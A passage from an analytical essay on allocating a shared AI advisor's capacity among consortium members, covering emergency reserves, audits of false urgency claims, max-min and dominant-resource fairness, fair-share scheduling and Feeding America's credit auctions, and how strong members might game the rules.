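A reserve of this size would not cover a disaster. If E's epidemic needs 250 units and the reserve holds 80, taking the other 170 from the remaining 920 units would cut ordinary work by about 18 per cent. The US proposal for large emergencies is to add about 20 per cent to normal computing capacity and use it for everyday research in quiet times. In return for the extra machines, computing centres would have to give up a much larger part of their systems in a crisis. The example consortium would have to buy 200 more units a quarter, including the human checkers, who may be harder to find than computers.

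Pooling reserves requires much less capacity, though members might prefer to keep their own so that they can hide their emergencies from each other. If each of the five members averages 0.8 urgent questions a quarter, each needs 30 units to keep its own risk of a shortage below 2 per cent. Separate reserves would therefore total 150 units, compared with roughly 80 for a shared reserve, and E would have to set aside 60 per cent of its allocation.

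A shared reserve shifts capacity towards small members. Setting aside 80 units before dividing the rest in proportion to payment reduces A's allocation by 41.6 units and E's by only 4. If all five members have emergencies equally often, each gets about 8 units of urgent answers on average. A could reasonably see this as a subsidy. It might accept the arrangement in exchange for help in its own worst quarter, or ask that each member return the units it uses.

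### When members exaggerate the urgency

Members would be tempted to call their questions urgent often, because urgent questions would be answered sooner and perhaps without charge. PRACE had this problem in 2020 with "opportunistic science", proposals that used the pandemic to seek easy access to large computers. Its committee rejected some and sent others to the regular call. It also required laboratory testing for projects that screened possible drugs by computer, and only six of 17 got time.

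A consortium's director would often have no time for such checks, so they would have to be done afterwards in an audit. The simplest evidence is whether the member used the answer before its stated deadline. If a ministry says it must decide by Friday and then does nothing until the following month, it needs a good explanation. But the auditors should judge the request by what the ministry knew at the time. It may have had good reason to fear a bank run that never happened, and sometimes the best advice is to do nothing.

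The fine has to be larger than for an exaggerated summary in an ordinary round, because the auditors can't take back an answer that the member has already read. If jumping the queue is worth $G$ units and auditors recognise a false claim with probability $q$, the fine $P$ must satisfy

$$P \ge \frac{G}{q}.$$

When the gain from a false claim is worth 20 units and auditors catch 60 per cent of false claims, the fine must be at least 33 units. Auditors also mistake some honest claims for false ones. If they did so with one honest claim in ten, an honest member would lose 3.3 units per claim on average, which seems bearable. With only about 16 urgent questions a year, auditors could examine every one.

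Deducting urgent questions from the claimant's own share removes part of the temptation to make false claims, even before any audit. If the reserve only lends units and the member returns them from its next allocation, a false claim gains speed but no extra capacity. The drawback is that a member with a real emergency also loses part of its next allocation. Returning the units for five urgent questions would take more than E's whole quarterly share. A better version would deduct units for every claim at first and restore them once the auditors had accepted it.

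Publicity might also help. The Joint ALMA Observatory publishes how many discretionary requests each region submits and how many succeed, so a region that asks unusually often is easy to spot. A consortium could publish such counts every quarter. But publishing the reasons for a request immediately could start the panic that a ministry was trying to prevent. The Bank of England faced the same problem in autumn 2008, when it lent secretly to two failing banks, and it disclosed the loans about a year later. A similar delay would let other members judge the director's decisions without endangering the member that asked.

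Publishing answers immediately, as Hubble usually does with discretionary data, would discourage some false claims of urgency. This would have no drawback for questions about epidemics and floods, but doing so during a bank run would undermine efforts to stop it.

### Emergencies in countries that don't pay

So far an emergency has meant a member's own problem. A question about an epidemic in a poor country outside the consortium might be more important than anything the members wanted to ask, but that country would have no allocation and no vote.

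EuroHPC leaves such cases to its governing board, which represents its funders. Under the 2021 regulation, the board can give computing time to international organisations and users in any other country, but only in justified cases and taking the EU's interests into account. A country that urgently needed time would therefore have to persuade a board on which it has no seat, perhaps during a disaster.

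The International Charter on Space and Major Disasters is more open. The European and French space agencies started it after a United Nations conference in 1999, and other agencies have since joined. When a flood or earthquake strikes, an authorised user, normally a national disaster agency, contacts a 24-hour operator. The operator checks who is calling, and an on-call officer works out which members' satellites can photograph the area. The country pays nothing for the images.

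Since 2012, disaster agencies in countries that don't belong to the Charter have been able to register as authorised users. United Nations bodies can also make requests to help countries in need. Because registration comes before the disaster, nobody has to debate a country's eligibility while people wait for help. A shared advisor could register health ministries and disaster agencies in the same way.

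An advisor's answers differ from satellite images of a flood, which threaten few people's interests and come from satellites already in orbit. Checking the answers would take up scarce hours, and some answers could help a government against its neighbours. Non-members should therefore probably get access only for questions about a short list of harms, such as epidemics, natural disasters and famine, and only on condition that the answer becomes public.

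Someone outside the consortium could help decide what counts as a global need. The World Health Organization can declare an international health emergency, and using its declaration as a trigger would prevent A from blocking a request just because it disliked the country that sent it. But the declaration may come late. In January 2020, the organisation's expert committee met on the 22nd and 23rd and couldn't agree on whether the new coronavirus was an emergency, and the WHO didn't declare one until the 30th. A consortium could accept either an outside declaration or the support of any two members, so that one slow institution couldn't delay an urgent answer.

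Opening the reserve like this would take little capacity from members. If non-members added an average of one urgent question a quarter, an 80-unit reserve would fall short in 7 per cent of quarters instead of 2 per cent. Adding ten units to the reserve would reduce that to 3 per cent, and would take 5.2 units from A and half a unit from E.

Access alone might not be enough. A health ministry with few specialists may find it hard to write a precise question, assemble its data or act on a technical answer. The teams with the least experience got the least from the COVID-19 consortium. The Charter assigns each disaster a project manager who helps turn satellite data into information rescuers can use. A few staff could similarly help inexperienced askers use the advisor, with their hours charged to the reserve.

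## How strong members take more than their share, and rules that limit it

Members can lie about how much they need as well as how soon they need it. If the example consortium cuts every request by the same fraction, A can raise its grant from 450 units to about 621 by doubling its request. A member whose request is a fraction $s$ of the total requested gains about $10\,s(1-s)$ units for each 1 per cent it adds to its request, which is 2.5 units for A and 1.1 for E.

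A could go beyond doubling its request and claim 9,900 units, which would get it the full 900 it wants and leave 100 for the other four. They would then presumably inflate their own requests, as car dealers and other retailers do when a supplier runs short. Lariviere and Cachon, in *An Equilibrium Analysis of Linear, Proportional and Uniform Allocation*, found that retailers facing proportional cuts order more than they want, and then receive too much if there is no shortage. Liu (2012), in *Equilibrium Analysis of Capacity Allocation with Demand Competition*, adds that there may be no set of orders that every retailer would be content to keep.

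The consortium would be especially exposed to inflated requests. The model in *Cognitive Hierarchy in Capacity Allocation Games* predicts that orders rise when there are fewer retailers or when capacity shrinks, and the consortium has only five members and half the capacity they want. Inflated requests would also distort the records that staff need for deciding how much capacity to buy.

### Max-min fairness

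Max-min fairness makes the smallest grant as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. It is the equal-treatment rule from the first table of the example consortium, and staff can work it out in four steps:

1. Divide 1,000 units by five, which gives 200 each.
2. D wants only 150, so give it 150 and take back the other 50.
3. Divide the remaining 850 units among the other four, which gives 212.5 each.
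4. Stop, because all four want more than that.

If $r_i$ is member $i$'s request, its grant is

$$x_i = \min(r_i, \lambda),$$

where staff choose the ceiling $\lambda$ so that the grants add up to 1,000. A gets 212.5 units whether it claims 900 or 1,800, because a larger claim doesn't raise the ceiling. A smaller claim could only reduce its grant. D already has all it wants, so it has no reason to lie either.

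Sprumont (1991), in *The Division Problem with Single-Peaked Preferences*, proved that this is the only rule that is strategy-proof, efficient and anonymous. Efficient means that no member gets more than it wants in a shortage, and anonymous means that the rule ignores who is asking. His proof assumes that members can use any fraction of a unit, and that each member has an ideal amount and likes a grant less the further it falls above or below that amount.

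Anonymity means that a rule can't take payment into account. A consortium that gives up anonymity can set each member's ceiling in proportion to what that member pays, as in the rule for sharing out leftovers. Member A then gets 520 units and still gains nothing by exaggerating. Members can therefore debate whether payment should count without worrying that one choice would encourage more lying than the other.

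According to *Capacity Choice and Allocation*, no rule that makes retailers order truthfully can also maximise their total profit. In the consortium, max-min would give E 212.5 units even if the last 50 were worth much less to E than another 50 would be to A.

People also don't always see that honesty serves them best. In laboratory experiments described by the Zaragoza Logistics Center, participants playing retailers ordered their true demand 45 per cent of the time under max-min, compared with less than 10 per cent under proportional cuts. More than half the orders under max-min were still false. Governments might do better, because they would have more time and better advice than laboratory volunteers.

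Sprumont's assumptions fit questions imperfectly, because half an answer is often useless. If every question takes 20 units, a member with 212.5 units can ask ten and has 12.5 left over. Four such members leave 50 units idle, enough for two more questions. Parkes, Procaccia and Shah (2015) prove in *Beyond Dominant Resource Fairness* that when tasks can't be divided, no strategy-proof rule can always avoid this kind of waste and also leave everyone at least as well off as an equal split would. Carrying leftover units forward as credits would be a reasonable compromise.

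Rivalry is a bigger problem, because Sprumont assumes that members care only about their own grants. Liu's model of two competing car dealers shows what can happen when members also care about what their rivals get. Suppose the large dealer can charge 10 minus the total number of cars the two sell, the small one can charge 8 minus that total, and the cars cost them nothing. If six cars are available, the large dealer wants four and the small one wants two, so there is no shortage. The small dealer makes a profit of 4. But if it orders three cars, max-min gives each dealer three, and the small dealer's profit rises to 6 because it takes a sale from its rival.

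D could do something similar by claiming 200 units instead of 150. All five members would then get 200, leaving D with 50 units it didn't need and each of the others with 12.5 fewer. The consortium could deduct unused units from D's next grant, but D could avoid the deduction by asking pointless questions. *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)*, by Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, describes a similar case at a search company that gave dedicated machines to users who kept them busy enough. Some users ran empty loops to reach the target.

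### When machines and checkers are both scarce

Max-min divides one resource, but an advisor needs both computing and people to check its answers. The advisor unit adds the two, and giving members equal totals can be unfair. Ghodsi and colleagues give an example of a cluster with 70 processors and 70 gigabytes of memory. One user needs two processors and two gigabytes per task, and the other needs one processor and two gigabytes. If their totals are equal, the first user gets 43 per cent of each resource and would be better off with half the cluster to itself.

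In 2011, Ghodsi and colleagues proposed dominant resource fairness to fix this. A member's dominant resource is the one of which it needs the largest fraction of the supply, and the rule applies max-min to those fractions. Let $d_{ir}$ be the fraction of resource $r$ that member $i$ needs for each unit of its dominant share. If members could use any amount, each would get the same dominant share:

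$$x = \frac{1}{\max_r \sum_i d_{ir}}.$$

Suppose only A and B share the advisor, with 900 hours of checking and 1,000 machine-hours. Each of A's questions takes 2 hours of checking and 10 machine-hours, so A's dominant resource is computing. Each of B's takes 9 hours of checking and 2 machine-hours, so B's is checking. If each member gets a share $x$ of their dominant resource, together they use 1.22$x$ of the checking and 1.2$x$ of the computing. Checking runs out first, when $x$ is about 0.82. Each member can then ask about 82 questions, compared with 50 if they split both resources in half.

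A can't do better by lying. If it claims its questions need 4 hours of checking each, the number it can ask falls to 69. If it claims they need only 1 hour, it gets slightly more computing but only enough checking for 42 questions.

Parkes and colleagues extended the rule to members with different contributions and proved that groups can't gain by misreporting together. Their proof assumes that each member needs resources in fixed proportions and can divide its tasks. The total value of the results may be poor, though. With two resources, it can be roughly half the best possible total, and any strategy-proof rule has the same weakness.

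Another difficulty is that jobs arrive and finish at different times. *Enhanced Cluster Computing Performance* (2014) criticises this line of research for ignoring these differences, because a job with more resources finishes sooner and frees them for the next one. A fixed quarterly round would largely avoid the problem. Members could still mislabel their questions if different kinds had separate quotas. Ghodsi and colleagues mention a cloud provider that had separate quotas for two stages of data processing, map and reduce. When users found that the map quota was low, they ran map work under the reduce quota. Staff should therefore measure what each question uses instead of relying on its label.

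### Fair-share scheduling on supercomputers

Many supercomputers use a different approach, in which a user's priority falls as its recent use rises. Slurm, a program that decides which jobs run next, has a simple formula for this. In SchedMD's *Classic Fairshare Algorithm*, from the company that develops Slurm, the fair-share factor is

$$F = 2^{-U/S},$$

where $S$ is the user's share of the machine and $U$ is its fraction of recent use, adjusted for what others in the same account have used. A user that has used exactly its share gets 0.5. Someone who has used nothing gets 1, and heavy users approach zero. Slurm has used a newer method called Fair Tree by default since version 19.05, but centres can still choose the classic formula.

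If the consortium's shares followed payments, a busy period for A might look like this.

| Member | Share | Recent use | Priority factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52% | 60% | 0.45 |
| B | 20% | 20% | 0.50 |
| C | 15% | 12% | 0.57 |
| D | 8% | 6% | 0.59 |
| E | 5% | 2% | 0.76 |

E's next question would go first. A gains nothing by requesting more than it needs, because the formula counts only what A uses. A can still use capacity that nobody else wants, so the machines don't sit idle while members wait.

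Slurm gives old use less weight than recent use. With a half-life of one quarter, use from last quarter counts half as much as use from this one. Suppose E has used its 5 per cent for years and then uses 25 per cent in an epidemic. Its weighted use rises to 15 per cent, three times its share, and its factor falls to 0.125. If it then asks nothing, the factor recovers to 0.35 after one quarter and 0.59 after two. By then, E has given up 100 of the 200 extra units it used, and most of the rest no longer counts against it.

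However, the formula penalizes A less. If A used 200 units more than its share, its factor would fall only from 0.5 to 0.44, because 200 units is small relative to its 52 per cent share. A could exceed its share every quarter with little loss of priority. A hard limit on the number of units by which any member can exceed its share would prevent this but would sometimes leave machines idle.

Priority can also depend on waiting time and job size, which SchedMD's *Multifactor Priority Plugin* lists among the factors that centres can include. An example configuration in DTU Physics' *Slurm job scheduler* sets a half-life of seven days and gives fair share ten times the weight of waiting time. With those weights and the classic formula, the longest possible wait adds only as much priority as a 0.1 difference in the fair-share factor. A's questions could then never overtake E's just by waiting.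 That might be acceptable for questions about pensions but not for those about a bank run, so urgent questions would still need a reserve.

Car makers often do the opposite and give more cars to dealers that have sold more. Cachon and Lariviere, in *Capacity Allocation Using Past Sales*, call this "turn-and-earn" and note that it lets retailers influence their future allocations. A consortium that based next year's quotas on this year's use would encourage members to ask questions they didn't need answered.

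### Credits and the food-bank auctions

Unlike these rules, credits let a member show that one question matters far more to it than another. Members receive a budget of artificial money, spend it on the questions they care about and save the rest. The best evidence comes from Feeding America, a charity that distributes donated food to about 210 regional food banks.

Until 2005, Feeding America queued food banks by how much food each had received relative to the number of poor people in its area. *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (Prendergast 2017) describes the problems with this system. The food bank at the front had four to six hours to accept a truckload, and a load it refused still counted as food received. Food banks got about three-quarters of their supply from other donors, but Feeding America knew little about what those donors gave, so it offered potatoes to the Idaho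 Food Bank when that food bank's warehouse was already full of them.

Prendergast, an economist, helped design the replacement. Each food bank gets a budget of "shares" based on local need and uses them to bid for truckloads in two sealed-bid auctions every weekday. The winner pays what it bid. At midnight, the charity divides the day's spending among all the food banks, again according to need. Food banks can save shares, but one that holds 200,000 receives no more. They can't exchange shares for money. The auctions were still running in November 2025, according to Marketplace's *How a market system helps Feeding America distribute food* (2025).

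The auctions showed large differences in what food banks wanted. A pound of cereal cost as much as 49 pounds of fresh produce. Prendergast called food banks that bought more expensive food than average "food rich" and the others "food poor". The food poor got 66 per cent more of the cheap food and 10 per cent more of the expensive food than they would have received in the equal mix under the old system. They benefited partly because the food rich left some of their shares unspent, which lowered prices for everyone else.

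The supply of food also rose by over 50 million pounds in the first year. It is hard to know how much of this the auctions caused, because there was no comparison group and Hurricane Katrina struck that summer. About 12 million pounds a year came from food banks selling their own surplus through the system, which is much easier to credit to the change.

Many of the food-bank directors involved had feared that a market would favour the strong. One told Prendergast, "I am a socialist. That's why I run a food bank", though he later became one of the system's keenest users. The design protects small food banks in several ways:

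- Bids are sealed, and the charity posts all food at least two hours ahead, so a large food bank gains nothing by having someone watch the auction until the last minute.
- Food banks with below-median need can borrow shares, and repay the loan with at least half of their later income.
- Several food banks can bid together and split a truckload.
- A food bank can ask the charity's staff to bid for it, or appeal to a committee of food-bank directors for more shares.

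Food banks used some of these options much more than others. From 2008 to 2011, about 11 per cent of all winning bids used credit. Among wins by food banks that could borrow, the share was almost a quarter. Joint bids made up less than 2 per cent of wins, though a few food banks relied on them. Hardly any food banks asked staff to bid, and none ever appealed to the committee. Prendergast concludes that small food banks weren't at a disadvantage. That seems likely, but he is judging his own design, and a small food bank might also not appeal because it expects to fail.

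The loan would be the most useful feature for a consortium. Like borrowing against a two-year balance, it would let E ask more questions during an epidemic than its quarterly budget allows.

A consortium with so few members should issue a fixed number of credits each quarter rather than return each day's spent credits to members. If it divided spent credits by contribution, A would get back 52 of every 100 credits it spent and E would get back 5, so A would in effect spend about half as many credits per unit as E. Among 210 food banks, the refund is too small to matter.

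It would also need a tight limit on savings. Suppose A receives 520 credits a quarter and saves them for two quarters while the others spend all of theirs. In the third quarter, A has 1,560 of the 2,040 credits and can buy about 76 per cent of the capacity. A gets fewer units over the three quarters than if it had spent steadily, because the others had the advisor to themselves for the first two. But A might think that worthwhile if a trade negotiation takes place in the third quarter.

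Prendergast says the auctions work partly because food arrives every day and food banks last for decades, so a food bank that loses an auction can wait for the next truck. This reasoning applies only to questions that can wait. Auctions where winners pay their own bids aren't strategy-proof, since a bidder gains by offering less than a load is worth to it. Prendergast wanted winners to pay the second-highest bid, which reduces this incentive, but the committee thought "you pay what you bid" was clearer.

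### Proxies, trades, seats and private AI

A strong member can follow all these rules and still get more than its intended share. Nobody has measured how states would do this with a shared advisor, so we have to infer the likely tactics from how the rules work.

**Proxy members.** A could control another member, or pay a friendly state to join. Max-min is very vulnerable to this. If A brought in two states that asked whatever it told them to, the seven members would get about 143 units each. A would control 429 units instead of 212.5, and B, C and E would each lose about 70. The proof by Parkes and colleagues that groups can't gain by lying together doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that members don't give each other their answers.

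Shares based on payment remove the gain from adding members, just as weighted odds removed the gain from splitting lottery tickets. If the consortium also wants some equal treatment, it could count members under common control as one. But control is hard to prove. A poor country that depends on A's aid may ask A's questions without any written agreement, and ALMA's rules against applying through an easier region are similarly hard to enforce when partners are willing. Sometimes the two countries will also want to know the same thing.

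**Trading.** E might sell its 50 units to A for money or a loan. If E has no good questions that quarter, both gain and nobody else loses. But E's government might sell units that its people need, and A could exceed every limit on its share by buying more.

Trading can also reward lying about needs, even in a perfectly competitive market. Ghodsi and colleagues give an example with two users who each start with half of a computer's nine processors and 18 gigabytes of memory. One user's tasks each need three processors and one gigabyte. She ends up with about 55 per cent of the processors if she tells the truth, but 60 per cent if she claims that each task needs two gigabytes.

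The consortium could ban private sales and have members return unwanted units to a common pool. *Strategy-Proof Division with Single-Peaked Preferences and Individual Endowments* (1998) describes a strategy-proof way to redistribute them that leaves nobody worse off. Suppose members start with contribution-weighted shares and A wants only 400 of its 520 units. The other four split the spare 120 equally, so B ends up with 230, C with 180, D with 110 and E with 80. Since A gets nothing for the units it gives up, it may prefer to trade them secretly to another member, and the consortium can't easily detect a trade made in exchange for a vote at the United Nations.

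**Committee seats.** Quotas don't protect members from a committee that favours A's questions. The consortium could draw its reviewers by lot from a list that all five members accept. If the list has 30 experts and ten lean towards A, A's sympathisers would hold a majority on a panel of five about 19 per cent of the time, and on a panel of nine about 10 per cent. Larger panels reduce this risk, but they take more hours from people who could be checking answers. Drawing lots also doesn't help much if most of the world's experts on a subject trained in A and still work with its universities.

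Technical committees also need oversight. Ten machine-hours currently count as one advisor unit, so a question that takes 5 hours of checking and 50 machine-hours uses 10 units. If A persuaded a committee to count 20 machine-hours as one unit, the same question would use 7.5, and members with computing-heavy questions would get more from the same quota without any quota table showing it. The consortium could set the rate by a published formula based on which resource has the longer queue, but someone would still have to collect the data and decide when to change the formula.

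**A private AI.** Member A may own a system nearly as good as the shared advisor. The nearest parallel is a food bank that gets plenty of food from its own donors. A could use its private system for ordinary questions and save its allocation for the hardest ones. It could also draft stronger requests, check answers faster and threaten more credibly to leave.

If A's private system could answer half of its questions, A would honestly request 450 units instead of 900. Under proportional cuts, the honest request would reduce its grant from 450 units to 290, so A would have good reason to hide the system. Under max-min, A would get 212.5 units either way and have no reason to hide it, but would still get as much as members with no other system to use.

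The consortium could give larger budgets to members without strong systems, and ask each applicant to submit its own system's best attempt with every request. Reviewers would reject a request if that attempt was good enough. But A could deliberately submit a poor attempt, and no state is likely to let rivals inspect its best model.

Credits partly avoid this problem because staff don't need to know what A owns. Feeding America didn't know what was in its food banks' warehouses, and those with plenty of food still left shares unspent. But they had to pay to transport whatever they won, so taking food they didn't need cost them real money. A state, by contrast, may be glad to spend credits on questions it could answer itself if that keeps the advisor from a rival.

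### One full round

A consortium can combine several rules so that no single trick affects the whole allocation. For example, it could set aside 100 units for urgent questions, split 300 equally, divide 400 by contribution and award 200 on merit. Members would negotiate the actual amounts.

For the merit row, we assume that reviewers find all the questions equally good, so each member wins merit units in proportion to what it still wants.

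| Units | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal part | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Contribution part | 208 | 80 | 60 | 32 | 20 |
| Before merit and urgent awards | 268 | 140 | 120 | 92 | 80 |
| Merit part | 97 | 40 | 28 | 9 | 26 |
| Total without urgent awards | 365 | 180 | 148 | 101 | 106 |

A gets 365 units, much less than the 520 it would have under a pure payment rule. Whether A would accept this depends on what it could get by going alone. By the earlier formula, 365 units is better as long as building the advisor takes at least 24 per cent of the consortium's budget.

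**A inflates its request.** If A claims 1,800 units instead of 900, its 268 guaranteed units don't change. If reviewers believe the extra questions are as good as the real ones, A's merit award rises from 97 units to 139. That gain of 42 is about 25% of the 171 units A would gain under proportional cuts, and reviewers who recognised the padding would reduce it further. A cap of 80 merit units per member would remove the gain, since A would reach the cap with honest requests. But the consortium would then have to turn down some of A's questions even in a quarter when they were the best.

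**A uses E as a proxy.** A then controls 348 units: its own 268 and E's guaranteed 80. If the consortium could prove this and treated the two as one member, they would get 303 units together, and B, C and D would each gain 15. The equal part also rewards A for creating new members. If A gave up one percentage point of its own contribution to pay for a new puppet state, each of the six members would get 50 units from the equal part, so A and its puppet would get 100 between them instead of the 60 A got alone. The consortium could reserve the equal part for its five founders, but that would also exclude genuine newcomers, which would probably be small and poor.

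**A falsely claims urgency.** Suppose A gets 40 units from the reserve for a question that could have waited. If urgent answers don't count against its allocation, A's total rises from 365 to 405 units. Deducting the 40 units from that allocation until an audit accepts the claim would cancel the gain.

Other members could still suffer, because only 60 units remain for real emergencies. If four more urgent questions are expected that quarter, at 10 units each, the chance that the reserve runs out rises from 0.3 per cent to 11 per cent. The consortium could require two other members to agree before anyone draws more than 20 units, though that would delay a member with a real disaster.

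The penalty for a false claim should also depend on the member's size. A fixed penalty of 40 units would take half of E's guaranteed allocation but only 15 per cent of A's. A penalty of half the next quarter's guaranteed units would take 40 units from E and 134 from A.
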